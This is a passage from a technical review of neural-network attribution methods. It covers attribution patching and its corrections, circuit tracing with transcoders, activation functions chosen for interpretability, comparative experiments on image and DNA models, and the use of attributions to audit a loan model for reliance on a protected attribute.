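Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the cure that Integrated Gradients offers for saturation. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), scores the connection from one component to another. If the sending component's output is a on the first prompt and a′ on the second, and b is the receiving component's input, the score is

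(a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂b, evaluated at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the two prompts (the vectors that represent their words), and L is the negative of the output measure. Five steps were enough, far fewer than Integrated Gradients usually needs. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this may be because two similar prompts lie much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

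They used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections that should reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, they gave every other connection its value from the second prompt and measured how much of the original performance survived. On GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, they compared circuits for six tasks:

- On subject-verb agreement, circuits from plain attribution patching failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG found faithful circuits that were much smaller.
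- When the model had to name a country from its capital, EAP-IG preserved at least 0.2 more of the performance, on a scale where 1 is the full model.
- When the model had to work out which of two people receives an object, both methods stalled at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, but their sizes were not consistently more accurate than those of plain attribution patching. EAP-IG was mainly better at identifying the few most important connections. Averaging the gradients at the two prompts, without the intermediate points on the path, did about as well on five of the six tasks.

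Plain attribution patching can be particularly misleading in a fully trained model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that the method's scores correlated negatively with the exact effects once training had converged, and used Integrated Gradients on the components instead.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, the method in *RelP*, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with LRP's backward signal. Like conservative propagation, it holds attention weights and normalisation scales constant. It needs only one backward pass.

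The paper tested relevance patching on eight language models with the task about two people and an object. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching improved the correlation less for attention outputs. On a small Pythia model, it found circuits of learned features that were about as faithful as those from ten-step Integrated Gradients.

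The improvement may not come from LRP's treatment of GELU, because the method also changes the rules for attention and normalisation. In the one-unit example, LRP's multiplier f(z)/z is 0.001 at z = −3 and 0.977 at z = 2, so relevance patching predicts changes of 0.007 and −4.89, hardly better than attribution patching. DeepLIFT's multiplier would be exact there because it uses the unit's values on both prompts. *RelP* cites Nanda's view that normalisation is a major reason why attribution patching fails on the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. Holding the normalisation scale constant may therefore explain more of the gain than the GELU rule does.

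### Second-order corrections and the comparisons of 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the swap. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the corrected estimate is

effect ≈ δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ

For large swaps, they divide δ into several steps and apply the correction at each. The one-unit example shows why this is necessary:

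| Method | Change when z goes from −3 to 2 | Change when z goes from 2 to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | 1.959 | −1.959 |
| Attribution patching | −0.060 | −5.426 |
| Relevance patching | 0.007 | −4.886 |
| Average slope at five points, as in EAP-IG | 1.403 | −2.500 |
| One second-order correction | −0.448 | −6.776 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | 1.974 | −1.967 |

A single correction makes the estimate worse in both directions, while five steps bring it within 1% of the true value.

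Zhang and Wang compared methods on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results for attention heads. "People" is the task about two people and an object, and "facts" is factual recall. Each number is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
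|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, people | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, people | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, people | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, people | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

The Gemma result is puzzling because Integrated Gradients along the swap must equal the exact effect with enough steps, yet an error of about 41% remains. The five-step correction leaves almost the same error, which suggests that more steps wouldn't help and that the estimates differ from the measured effects for some reason other than curvature.

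The comparison doesn't include AtP\*, relevance patching or EAP-IG, so it doesn't show which of the less compute-intensive repairs is best. (The Integrated Gradients column moves one head at a time, which takes far more compute than EAP-IG's single path for the whole input.) In applied work, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses EAP-IG and calls its performance state-of-the-art, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both EAP-IG and relevance patching.

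Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network and not from the patched unit's own activation function. The curvature of the output with respect to z was 2 to 66 times f″(z), the two hardly correlated, and correcting the estimate with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors above 750%. But this comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = (dM/df) · f″(z) + (d²M/df²) · f′(z)²

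The unit's own contribution to the curvature is f″(z) multiplied by dM/df, the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activation. This rate differs between units in size and sign, so f″(z) alone could be a poor predictor even if all later layers were linear.

Another of their results suggests that the unit's own activation function matters a great deal. The second-order correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for units scored before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for units scored after it, so the advice to score units after the activation function still looks sound. The error for an attention head's output must come from later layers, because no activation function acts on that output within the head.

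An option that takes less computation is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They measured a sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the highest-scoring components. Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. On factual recall, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

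### Replacing the nonlinear layers

One can also replace the layers that distort the gradient instead of correcting the gradient itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an interpretable feature typically combines very many units, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder is a wide substitute layer that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few of the transcoder's units active at a time. Researchers call these units features because many of them respond to a recognisable concept.

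Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built attribution graphs from such features at Anthropic. Their features use JumpReLU, which outputs z if z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they treat the parts of the model as follows:

| Part of the model | Treatment in the graph |
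|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | Features replace them, and a fixed error term supplies whatever the features miss |
| Attention weights | Frozen at their values on this prompt |
| Normalisation denominators | Frozen at their values on this prompt |
| Thresholds of the features | Kept, as the only remaining nonlinearity |

Direct effects between features are then linear. The effect of feature s on feature t is its activation aₛ times a weight, and the effects of all features, tokens and error terms on t add up exactly to t's pre-activation. The calculation does not use the slope of GELU or SiLU. For example, suppose effects of 2, −0.5 and 0.3 reach a feature with a threshold of 1. Its pre-activation and output are both 1.8. Removing the source that contributes 2 lowers the pre-activation by 2, to −0.2, but lowers the output by 1.8, to 0.

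All activations and logits also match the original model on this prompt. However, the error terms guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the features compute the answer in the same way as the model. Several measurements show how much the replacement misses:

- Without error terms or frozen parts, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.
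- The features' reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The rest started at error terms.
- When the researchers perturbed the replacement and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

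Freezing attention has the same drawback as treating LSTM gates as constants. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes some of their graphs essentially useless. Their perturbation experiments on individual prompts also kept attention fixed, so they can't reveal what the freezing hides. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

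The graphs also omit inactive features, much as a gradient omits inactive ReLUs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that make the model decline to answer. The graph for a familiar name doesn't show this suppression by default, even though the suppression helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

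It may be possible to trace circuits without a replacement model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own feed-forward units can describe its behaviour as sparsely as learned features do. They used gradients to trace circuits through these units. Ameisen and colleagues had found raw units much worse than learned features, but they set all units below a threshold to zero. Using the original units avoids reconstruction error, but the scores again depend on how the backward pass treats the model's activation functions.

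### Activation functions chosen for interpretability

A developer who trains a new model could also choose an activation function that makes its units easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward layers with SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight within the layer:

SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

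In SoLU, large values suppress small ones. For three units with pre-activations 4, 1 and 1, SoLU outputs 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, while GELU outputs 4.00, 0.84 and 0.84. This suppression makes the layer less likely to spread a concept over many units.

*Softmax Linear Units* reports that SoLU substantially increased the share of units that appeared to respond to a concept people could name, with little to no loss in performance. People judged the units in randomised, blinded experiments. But the paper also found some evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by letting concepts share units. If so, SoLU may make some concepts easier to find by pushing others into activations too small to notice. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong post about the paper, warns more generally that many interpretability methods, such as saliency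 maps, have convinced researchers and later turned out to work less well than they seemed to.

Units that are easier to label are not necessarily easier to attribute to. SoLU makes each unit's output depend on all the pre-activations in the layer, so a single multiplier g(z) per unit no longer describes the backward pass. In the example above, a small increase in the second pre-activation lowers the first unit's output almost twice as much as it raises the second unit's. The softmax can also saturate, as it does in attention.

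Bilinear layers go further and remove the activation function altogether. A SwiGLU layer without its SiLU is an example:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here Wx and Vx are the two weighted sums, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) credits Sharkey with the suggestion that such layers are easier to interpret. Without biases, any weighted sum of the layer's outputs has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ gives

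xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

Each term shows which input direction matters and whether it raises or lowers the output. This holds for all inputs, whereas an attribution graph applies only to the prompt it was computed on.

Attribution also becomes simpler within a single bilinear layer. For example, S = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂² equals 5 at (3, 2). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of 9 and −4, half of the gradient × input scores, as with squared ReLU. If a patch lowers x₁ from 3 to 1, attribution patching predicts a change of −12. Adding the second-order correction of 4 gives −8, which is exact because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms. These advantages weaken with depth. Two stacked bilinear layers compute a polynomial of degree four, and ten compute one of degree 1,024. A transformer with bilinear layers would also still contain softmaxes and normalisation.

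Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found interpretable structure in the eigenvectors on toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They describe the layers' performance as competitive and call them a drop-in replacement for current activation functions. But a model that already uses SwiGLU computes something different, so the decomposition can't explain it exactly unless someone first replaces its layers and retrains it. Training choices also affect interpretability. *Weight-based Decomposition* found that weight decay and training with noise made the features of bilinear layers easier to interpret.

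## Experiments that compare activation functions

The SoLU study rated units rather than attributions. Few experiments test how activation functions affect the faithfulness of attributions. Most of those experiments train one network per activation function and run several attribution methods on each network, so they are better suited to comparing attribution methods than activation functions.

### Handwritten digits and Sensitivity-n

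Besides their four convolutional digit classifiers, Ancona and colleagues trained four fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, again one each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus. They trained all eight on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy varied little within each group, from 97.9% to 98.1% for the fully connected networks and from 98.6% to 99.1% for the convolutional ones.

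Their measure, Sensitivity-n, turns the requirement on sets of n features, mentioned earlier, into a test:

Σ_{i∈A} rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with all features in A set to 0), for every set A of n features

Since no method fully meets the requirement in a nonlinear model, they measured how close each one comes. They varied n from one pixel to about 80% of the image. For each image and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation, then averaged the correlations over about a thousand images.

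The function S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ at (1, 1, 1) shows why the result depends on n. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives scores of ½, ½ and 1, while occlusion gives 1, 1 and 1:

| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum of Integrated Gradients scores | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

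Occlusion gives the exact effect of removing any single feature, but it predicts the same drop in output for every pair. Integrated Gradients gets the effect of removing x₁ alone wrong, but it correctly predicts that removing x₁ and x₃ lowers the output more than removing x₁ and x₂. In the experiments, occlusion likewise did best for small n, and its correlation fell steadily as n grew.

On the digit networks, DeepLIFT gave attributions very similar to those of Integrated Gradients, while LRP failed with sigmoid and softplus, which have nonzero output when their input is zero. In the fully connected tanh network, the attributions from gradient × input were closer to those from occlusion than the other gradient-based methods' were. Saturation therefore seems to have caused little distortion there, at least for single pixels.

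A method can do well on sensitivity-n even if all its scores are a thousand times too small, because multiplying them by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation. The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Ancona and colleagues scaled the images with the background at −1 and the pen strokes at 1, so a pixel set to zero turned grey.

### Small networks and the EPC score

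Oliva and Lago-Fernández compared ReLU, SiLU, tanh and sigmoid. Their MNIST networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units. For Imagenette, they used two convolutional layers of ten filters each, followed by a layer of 20 units.

The deletion measure of theirs described earlier is called the Explainability-Performance Coefficient (EPC). With P for accuracy, its formula is:

EPC(k) = (k/100) · [P(top 100 − k percent kept) − P(bottom k percent kept)] / P(all features kept)

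The EPC score is the area under this curve from k = 0 to k = 100, divided by 50, which is the area under the line k/100. The score is therefore a weighted average of the accuracy gap as a fraction of the original accuracy. The weights grow with k, so three quarters of the total weight falls on tests in which the top group contains less than half of the features.

| Activation function | Data | Accuracy | Gradient × input | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
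|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | MNIST | not reported | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| SiLU | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Tanh | MNIST | 0.53 | 1.52 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| Sigmoid | MNIST | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| ReLU | Imagenette | not reported | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| SiLU | Imagenette | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Tanh | Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Sigmoid | Imagenette | 0.16 | – | – | – |

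The sigmoid network for Imagenette failed to train, so it has no scores. LRP again failed with sigmoid on MNIST, and more clearly on a table of bank loans, where it scored 0.08 compared with 0.66 for Integrated Gradients.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández warn that EPC scores are only comparable between attribution methods on the same network. On MNIST, for example, Integrated Gradients scored 1.77 with tanh and 0.94 with SiLU, but the score is divided by accuracy, and the tanh network classified only 53% of the images correctly. Multiplying by accuracy removes nearly all of tanh's apparent advantage, giving 0.94 for tanh, 0.91 for SiLU and 0.93 for sigmoid.

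The undivided tanh score is far above the network's accuracy of 0.53, so removing low-ranked pixels must have corrected many wrong predictions. This can happen if the attributions explain the correct class, because then the lowest-ranked pixels are evidence for other classes. The test therefore partly measures how well a method can correct a poor classifier's predictions.

The differences between methods on the same network mostly fit the theory. With a single hidden layer, Integrated Gradients equals DeepLIFT when both explain the logit, and with tanh or SiLU, LRP differs from DeepLIFT only because of the biases. As expected, LRP and Integrated Gradients scored within 0.03 of each other in these MNIST networks. In the tanh network for Imagenette, LRP scored 0.25 higher than gradient × input, which fits with LRP losing less to saturation. In the SiLU network, the gap was only 0.02.

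LRP's lead over Integrated Gradients in the tanh network for Imagenette, 0.91 to 0.83, is less certain. The evaluation used only 100 images and included no measure of how much the scores vary between training runs. Integrated Gradients also used only 20 steps, which may be too few if the tanh units saturate early on the path. Checking whether its attributions add up to the change in output along the path would have tested this.

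### Six activation functions in ResNet-50

Han and colleagues tested their method, SRD, on a much deeper network, ResNet-50. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with six different activation functions. One was ELU (exponential linear unit), which equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z. They measured fidelity as in their ImageNet test, which amounts to Sensitivity-n at a single value of n.

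| Method | Leaky ReLU | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | ELU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of the network* | *0.785* | *0.780* | *0.767* | *0.756* | *0.746* | *0.685* |
| SRD | 0.065 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.115 |
| FullGrad | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.171 | 0.209 | 0.107 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.001 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Gradient × input | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.004 | −0.024 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
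| Integrated Gradients | −0.001 | 0.006 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.014 | −0.012 | −0.009 | −0.023 | 0.026 | −0.017 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | – | 0.039 | – | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | −0.004 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.042 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Score-CAM | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
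| XGrad-CAM | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| LayerCAM | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.042 | −0.001 |

The table's columns run from the most accurate network to the least accurate. The last four methods are variants of Grad-CAM. FullGrad adds scores for the network's biases to the scores for the inputs.

SRD scored highest with every activation function, but even its best correlation, 0.214, explains less than 5% of the variation in output. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients scored close to zero throughout, so their results can't be used to tell which activation function suits them. Integrated Gradients also scored near zero on ImageNet, with a fidelity of −0.017 on VGG-16 and −0.016 on ResNet-50. In deep networks, either these methods or this test can fail so badly that any effect of the activation function can't be detected.

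Only SRD and FullGrad changed much with the activation function. Both did better with ELU, SiLU and GELU, which are smooth, than with ReLU and leaky ReLU, which have a kink. But the networks with these smooth functions were also less accurate. Excluding tanh, each less accurate network had higher SRD fidelity, from 0.065 with leaky ReLU to 0.214 with ELU, and FullGrad's results follow the same order. With only one network per activation function, it is impossible to tell whether smoothness, lower accuracy or chance produced the pattern.

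*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) prints the same table and accuracies, so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Known motifs in DNA

In genomics, researchers can test attributions without removing features. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short DNA patterns called motifs, and databases list many of them. Researchers can plant known motifs in random DNA, train a network to detect them and check whether the attribution map highlights where the motifs were planted.

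Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, used this approach to test the activation function f(z) = eᶻ. They applied it only in the first convolutional layer and kept ReLU in the later hidden layers. Because an exponential amplifies noise as well as signal, they expected that the first layer would have to suppress irrelevant patterns before the activation function.

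For the attribution test, the researchers generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters each. Sequences in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a core set for five proteins. Those in the negative class contained motifs drawn mostly from a background set of 100. They trained a shallow network and a deeper one with five hidden layers, each from ten random starting points. They then measured how well the attribution scores separated the positions inside planted motifs from all other positions.

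The exponential activation gave the best maps in both networks, although classification performance was similar. It did so with gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP (a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines) and in silico mutagenesis, which replaces each letter with the alternatives and records the change in output.

In silico mutagenesis uses no backward signal, so its improvement shows that the exponential changed what the network learned. The backward signal may have contributed to the gain for the other methods. The slope of eᶻ is eᶻ, so a filter with a pre-activation of 4 passes back about 55 times as much of the signal as one with a pre-activation of 0. ReLU passes back the same proportion of the signal through every active filter.

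Koo and Ploenzke also examined the filters, which are sets of weights that scan the sequence for patterns. The table compares ReLU and the exponential on several tasks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5. AUPR, a related measure, focuses on the positive cases.

| Measure | ReLU | Exponential |
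|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters that match a relevant motif, real DNA | 1.1% | 58.4% |
| Locating planted motifs from the filters' outputs, AUROC | 0.391 | 0.889 |
| Predicting accessible DNA in 164 cell types, AUPR | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| Predicting where the protein ZBED2 binds, AUROC | 0.882 | 0.898 |
| Predicting where the protein IRF1 binds, AUROC | 0.985 | 0.982 |

The filters became much more interpretable with almost no change in prediction accuracy. Similarly, in the attribution test, the deeper sigmoid network classified well compared with the shallow networks but produced much worse attribution maps.

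To test the effect of the function's shape more directly, Koo and Ploenzke shifted and rescaled sigmoid, tanh and ReLU to resemble an exponential for inputs between −4 and 4, and the attribution maps improved. Reshaping the exponential to resemble ReLU made the maps worse. Steepness alone can't explain the benefit, because a ReLU with a slope of 400 didn't improve the filters.

These results are also limited because the researchers judged the attribution maps for real DNA by eye. On synthetic DNA, they knew where the motifs were but not which ones each network used, so a correct map of a network that ignores some motifs would get a low score. They didn't test LRP, which would probably fail because an exponential activation outputs 1 when its input is 0.

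Some noise in DNA attribution maps has a different source. Networks usually represent each position by four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The gradient also covers changes that no real sequence can undergo, such as raising all four numbers at once. If a position holds an A and the gradients for A, C, G and T are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 2.0, gradient × input gives the A a score of 2.1, although the gradients predict that replacing it would change the output by at most 0.2. Subtracting the average of the four gradients reduces the score to 0.1. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* found that this correction made motifs stand out more clearly in maps of ReLU networks. A comparison of activation functions should apply the correction first, since the size of the average gradient may differ between networks.

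Other researchers adopted the exponential activation for the first layer of *ExplaiNN*, an interpretable network design for genomics, because it recovers motifs better.

### Accuracy, depth and masking

LRP's failure with sigmoid is the best-supported result, because two research groups found it, it follows from the formula, and other methods worked on the same networks. The experiments don't support a general ranking of activation functions. The DNA study provides good evidence for the exponential, but only in the first layer and on one kind of data.

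Accuracy is hard to hold constant because the same training procedure works better with some activation functions than with others. The 2026 revision of *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units* (Agarap, 2018) added experiments comparing ReLU, tanh and sigmoid over ten training runs each. Convolutional networks with sigmoid never did better than guessing on any of four image datasets, including MNIST. Yet Ancona and colleagues' sigmoid network, which had one fewer convolutional layer and a different optimiser, reached 98.6% on MNIST. Whether tanh or ReLU is more accurate also varies. On CIFAR-100, tanh was more accurate than ReLU in Agarap's small network (48.5% against 41.9%) but less accurate in Han and colleagues' ResNet-50 (68.5% against 78.0%).

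Poor training can even make a network look more interpretable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scored the legibility of transformers with several activation functions. Legibility rose as model quality fell, and every excluded training run scored above every run that converged. Legibility differs from faithful attribution, but Han and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern.

The comparisons provide limited evidence about deep networks. Differences between methods grow when a path crosses several activation functions. The networks with one hidden layer have no such paths, and although ResNet-50 does, most of the methods had almost no measurable fidelity on it.

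The choice of replacement values can reverse a ranking without any change to the network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández obtained these EPC scores for MobileNet, a pretrained image classifier:

| Removed pixels replaced by | Gradient × input | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Blurred image | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Grad-CAM ranked first when removed pixels were set to zero and last when they were blurred. It highlights compact regions, and removing these creates fewer artificial edges than removing scattered pixels. Part of the gain for Integrated Gradients may have come from its baseline, which was probably also the blurred image. This would favour methods that use a baseline. With blurring, a one-step version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.68 and gradient × input scored 0.41, although the two methods are equivalent when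 the baseline is zero.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, examined the problem on images, sound and EEG recordings of brain activity. They replaced features with zeros, with values interpolated from neighbouring features, or with values from an adversarial copy of the input, altered slightly to increase the network's error. The table shows the most faithful method according to each test. "Absolute" means the test ignored the signs of the scores.

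| Data | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad-CAM++ |
| Sound, waveform | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Integrated Gradients, absolute | Gradient, absolute |
| Sound, spectrogram | SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad, absolute |
| EEG, spatial | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad, squared |
| EEG, temporal | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input, absolute | SmoothGrad, squared |
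| EEG, spectral | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | Gradient |

The adversarial test disagreed with both other tests in all six cases. To find out which test to trust, Hsieh and colleagues also scored random attributions. Removing the highest-ranked features of a random map should do as much damage as removing the lowest-ranked ones, so any average difference comes from the test itself. This difference was generally smallest in the adversarial test.

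It is still unclear which replacement to use when comparing activation functions. The adversarial copy is made using the network's own gradients, so kinks and saturation in the activation function may affect the test as well as the attribution maps. Researchers would have to repeat the check with random attributions for each activation function.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines deep networks, matched accuracy and known ground truth. Ancona and colleagues matched accuracy but didn't know which pixels their networks used. Han and colleagues used a deep network, but accuracy varied by ten percentage points. Koo and Ploenzke came closest, with planted motifs and similar accuracy, but they tested attributions on networks with at most five hidden layers and changed only the first activation function.

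A better experiment could use images in which the class depends only on whether two small patches have the same colour. The patches would appear at random positions on unrelated backgrounds. Neither patch alone determines the class, so an accurate network has to use both. Researchers could confirm this by recolouring one patch, which should change the prediction, and by replacing the background, which shouldn't.

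To compare activation functions, researchers would train networks of several depths with each function, from at least ten random starting points. They would need to tune the learning rate and initial weights separately for each function. The task should be easy enough for all the networks to reach nearly the same accuracy when fully trained, because matching accuracy by stopping the faster learners early would leave those networks only partly trained.

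The researchers could then score each map by how much of its attribution falls on the two patches, using random maps as a control. They should include a method without a backward signal, such as recolouring or replacing small regions one at a time. If that method's maps also differ between activation functions, the networks have learned to respond differently. If only the gradient-based maps differ, the backward signal is the more likely cause. The researchers could test this directly by changing the backward multiplier while keeping the weights fixed.

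## Using attributions to audit a trained model

An auditor usually gets one finished model and has to say whether it uses a certain feature, such as a protected attribute like sex or ethnic origin in a loan model, or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Unlike researchers who plant motifs in DNA, the auditor doesn't know the right answer. The auditor needs further premises to infer from an attribution score near zero that the model doesn't use the feature, or from a high score that it does. The activation function can make several of these premises false.

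### A loan model

Suppose a bank scores its applicants with

y = tanh(3a) + 0.1b

where a is the protected attribute (0 or 1) and b is income on some scale. For an applicant with a = b = 1, the scores are:

| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to 0 | 0.995 | 0.100 |

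Gradient × input ranks income first, although the protected attribute contributes about ten times as much. This happens because the tanh unit is saturated. Its slope at z = 3 is 0.0099, and multiplying that by the weight of 3 gives about 0.03.

Switching to Integrated Gradients helps only with a suitable baseline. If 90% of applicants have a = 1 and the baseline is the average, a = 0.9, then feature a gets a score of tanh(3) − tanh(2.7) = 0.004. But no real applicant has a = 0.9, and the relevant comparison for a question about discrimination is with the other group, a = 0.

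### From a score near zero to "the model does not use it"

Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. The reported score is the value that the method defines.
2. If a feature's score is zero for an applicant, no realistic change to the feature would alter that applicant's result.
3. What holds for the audited applicants holds for everyone the model will score.
4. The other inputs don't carry the same information.

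The first premise can fail because software estimates the integral in Integrated Gradients from a limited number of points. If the loan model contained tanh(300a), 20 evenly spaced midpoints would give a score of about 0.00002 instead of 1, because they all miss the narrow steep part near zero. Using ReLU does not prevent this, since ReLU(300a) − ReLU(300a − 1) has an equally narrow jump.

The second premise fails for gradient × input in the loan model. It also fails in ReLU networks where the output is flat or another feature keeps a unit inactive. With SiLU, even Integrated Gradients can miss an effect. If the output is SiLU(x) for a numerical feature x, the score at x = −8 with a zero baseline is −0.003, yet raising x to −1.28 would lower the output by 0.28. The score is the difference between the outputs at −8 and 0, so it doesn't reflect the dip between them.

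The third premise depends on which units the audit data activate. Suppose the model also contains ReLU(a + d − 1.5), where a is the protected attribute and d is 1 for applicants with large debts and 0 for others. For applicants without large debts, the unit is always inactive, and the methods above all score a at zero. For applicants with large debts, a changes the output by 0.5. An audit sample without such applicants would miss this effect. With GELU in place of ReLU, a would change the output by −0.054 even for applicants without large debts, so the same sample would reveal a connection, but with the opposite sign to the effect for applicants with large debts.

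The fourth premise doesn't depend on the activation function. A bank can delete the protected attribute from its data and still discriminate through postal codes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out this weakness of "fairness through unawareness". Auditors therefore have to say which kind of irrelevance they are testing. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes, among others, a statistical kind (predictions are independent of the attribute), a causal kind (intervening on the attribute changes nothing) and a proxy kind (a feature doesn't uniquely encode the attribute). A zero attribution for the protected attribute is at best evidence about the model's direct dependence on that one column.

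A finding about a proxy may also not hold after retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves, under symmetry assumptions, that if a proxy correlates strongly with a harmless feature and is about equally important, either one is almost equally likely to rank higher in a newly trained model. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduces these ranking flips to below 1%, but interchangeable features then come out as ties. An audit can still be right about the one model it examined, but the bank would need a new audit after training a replacement.

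### Why completeness doesn't rescue the inference

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the second premise can fail as badly as possible for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value, are both complete and linear.

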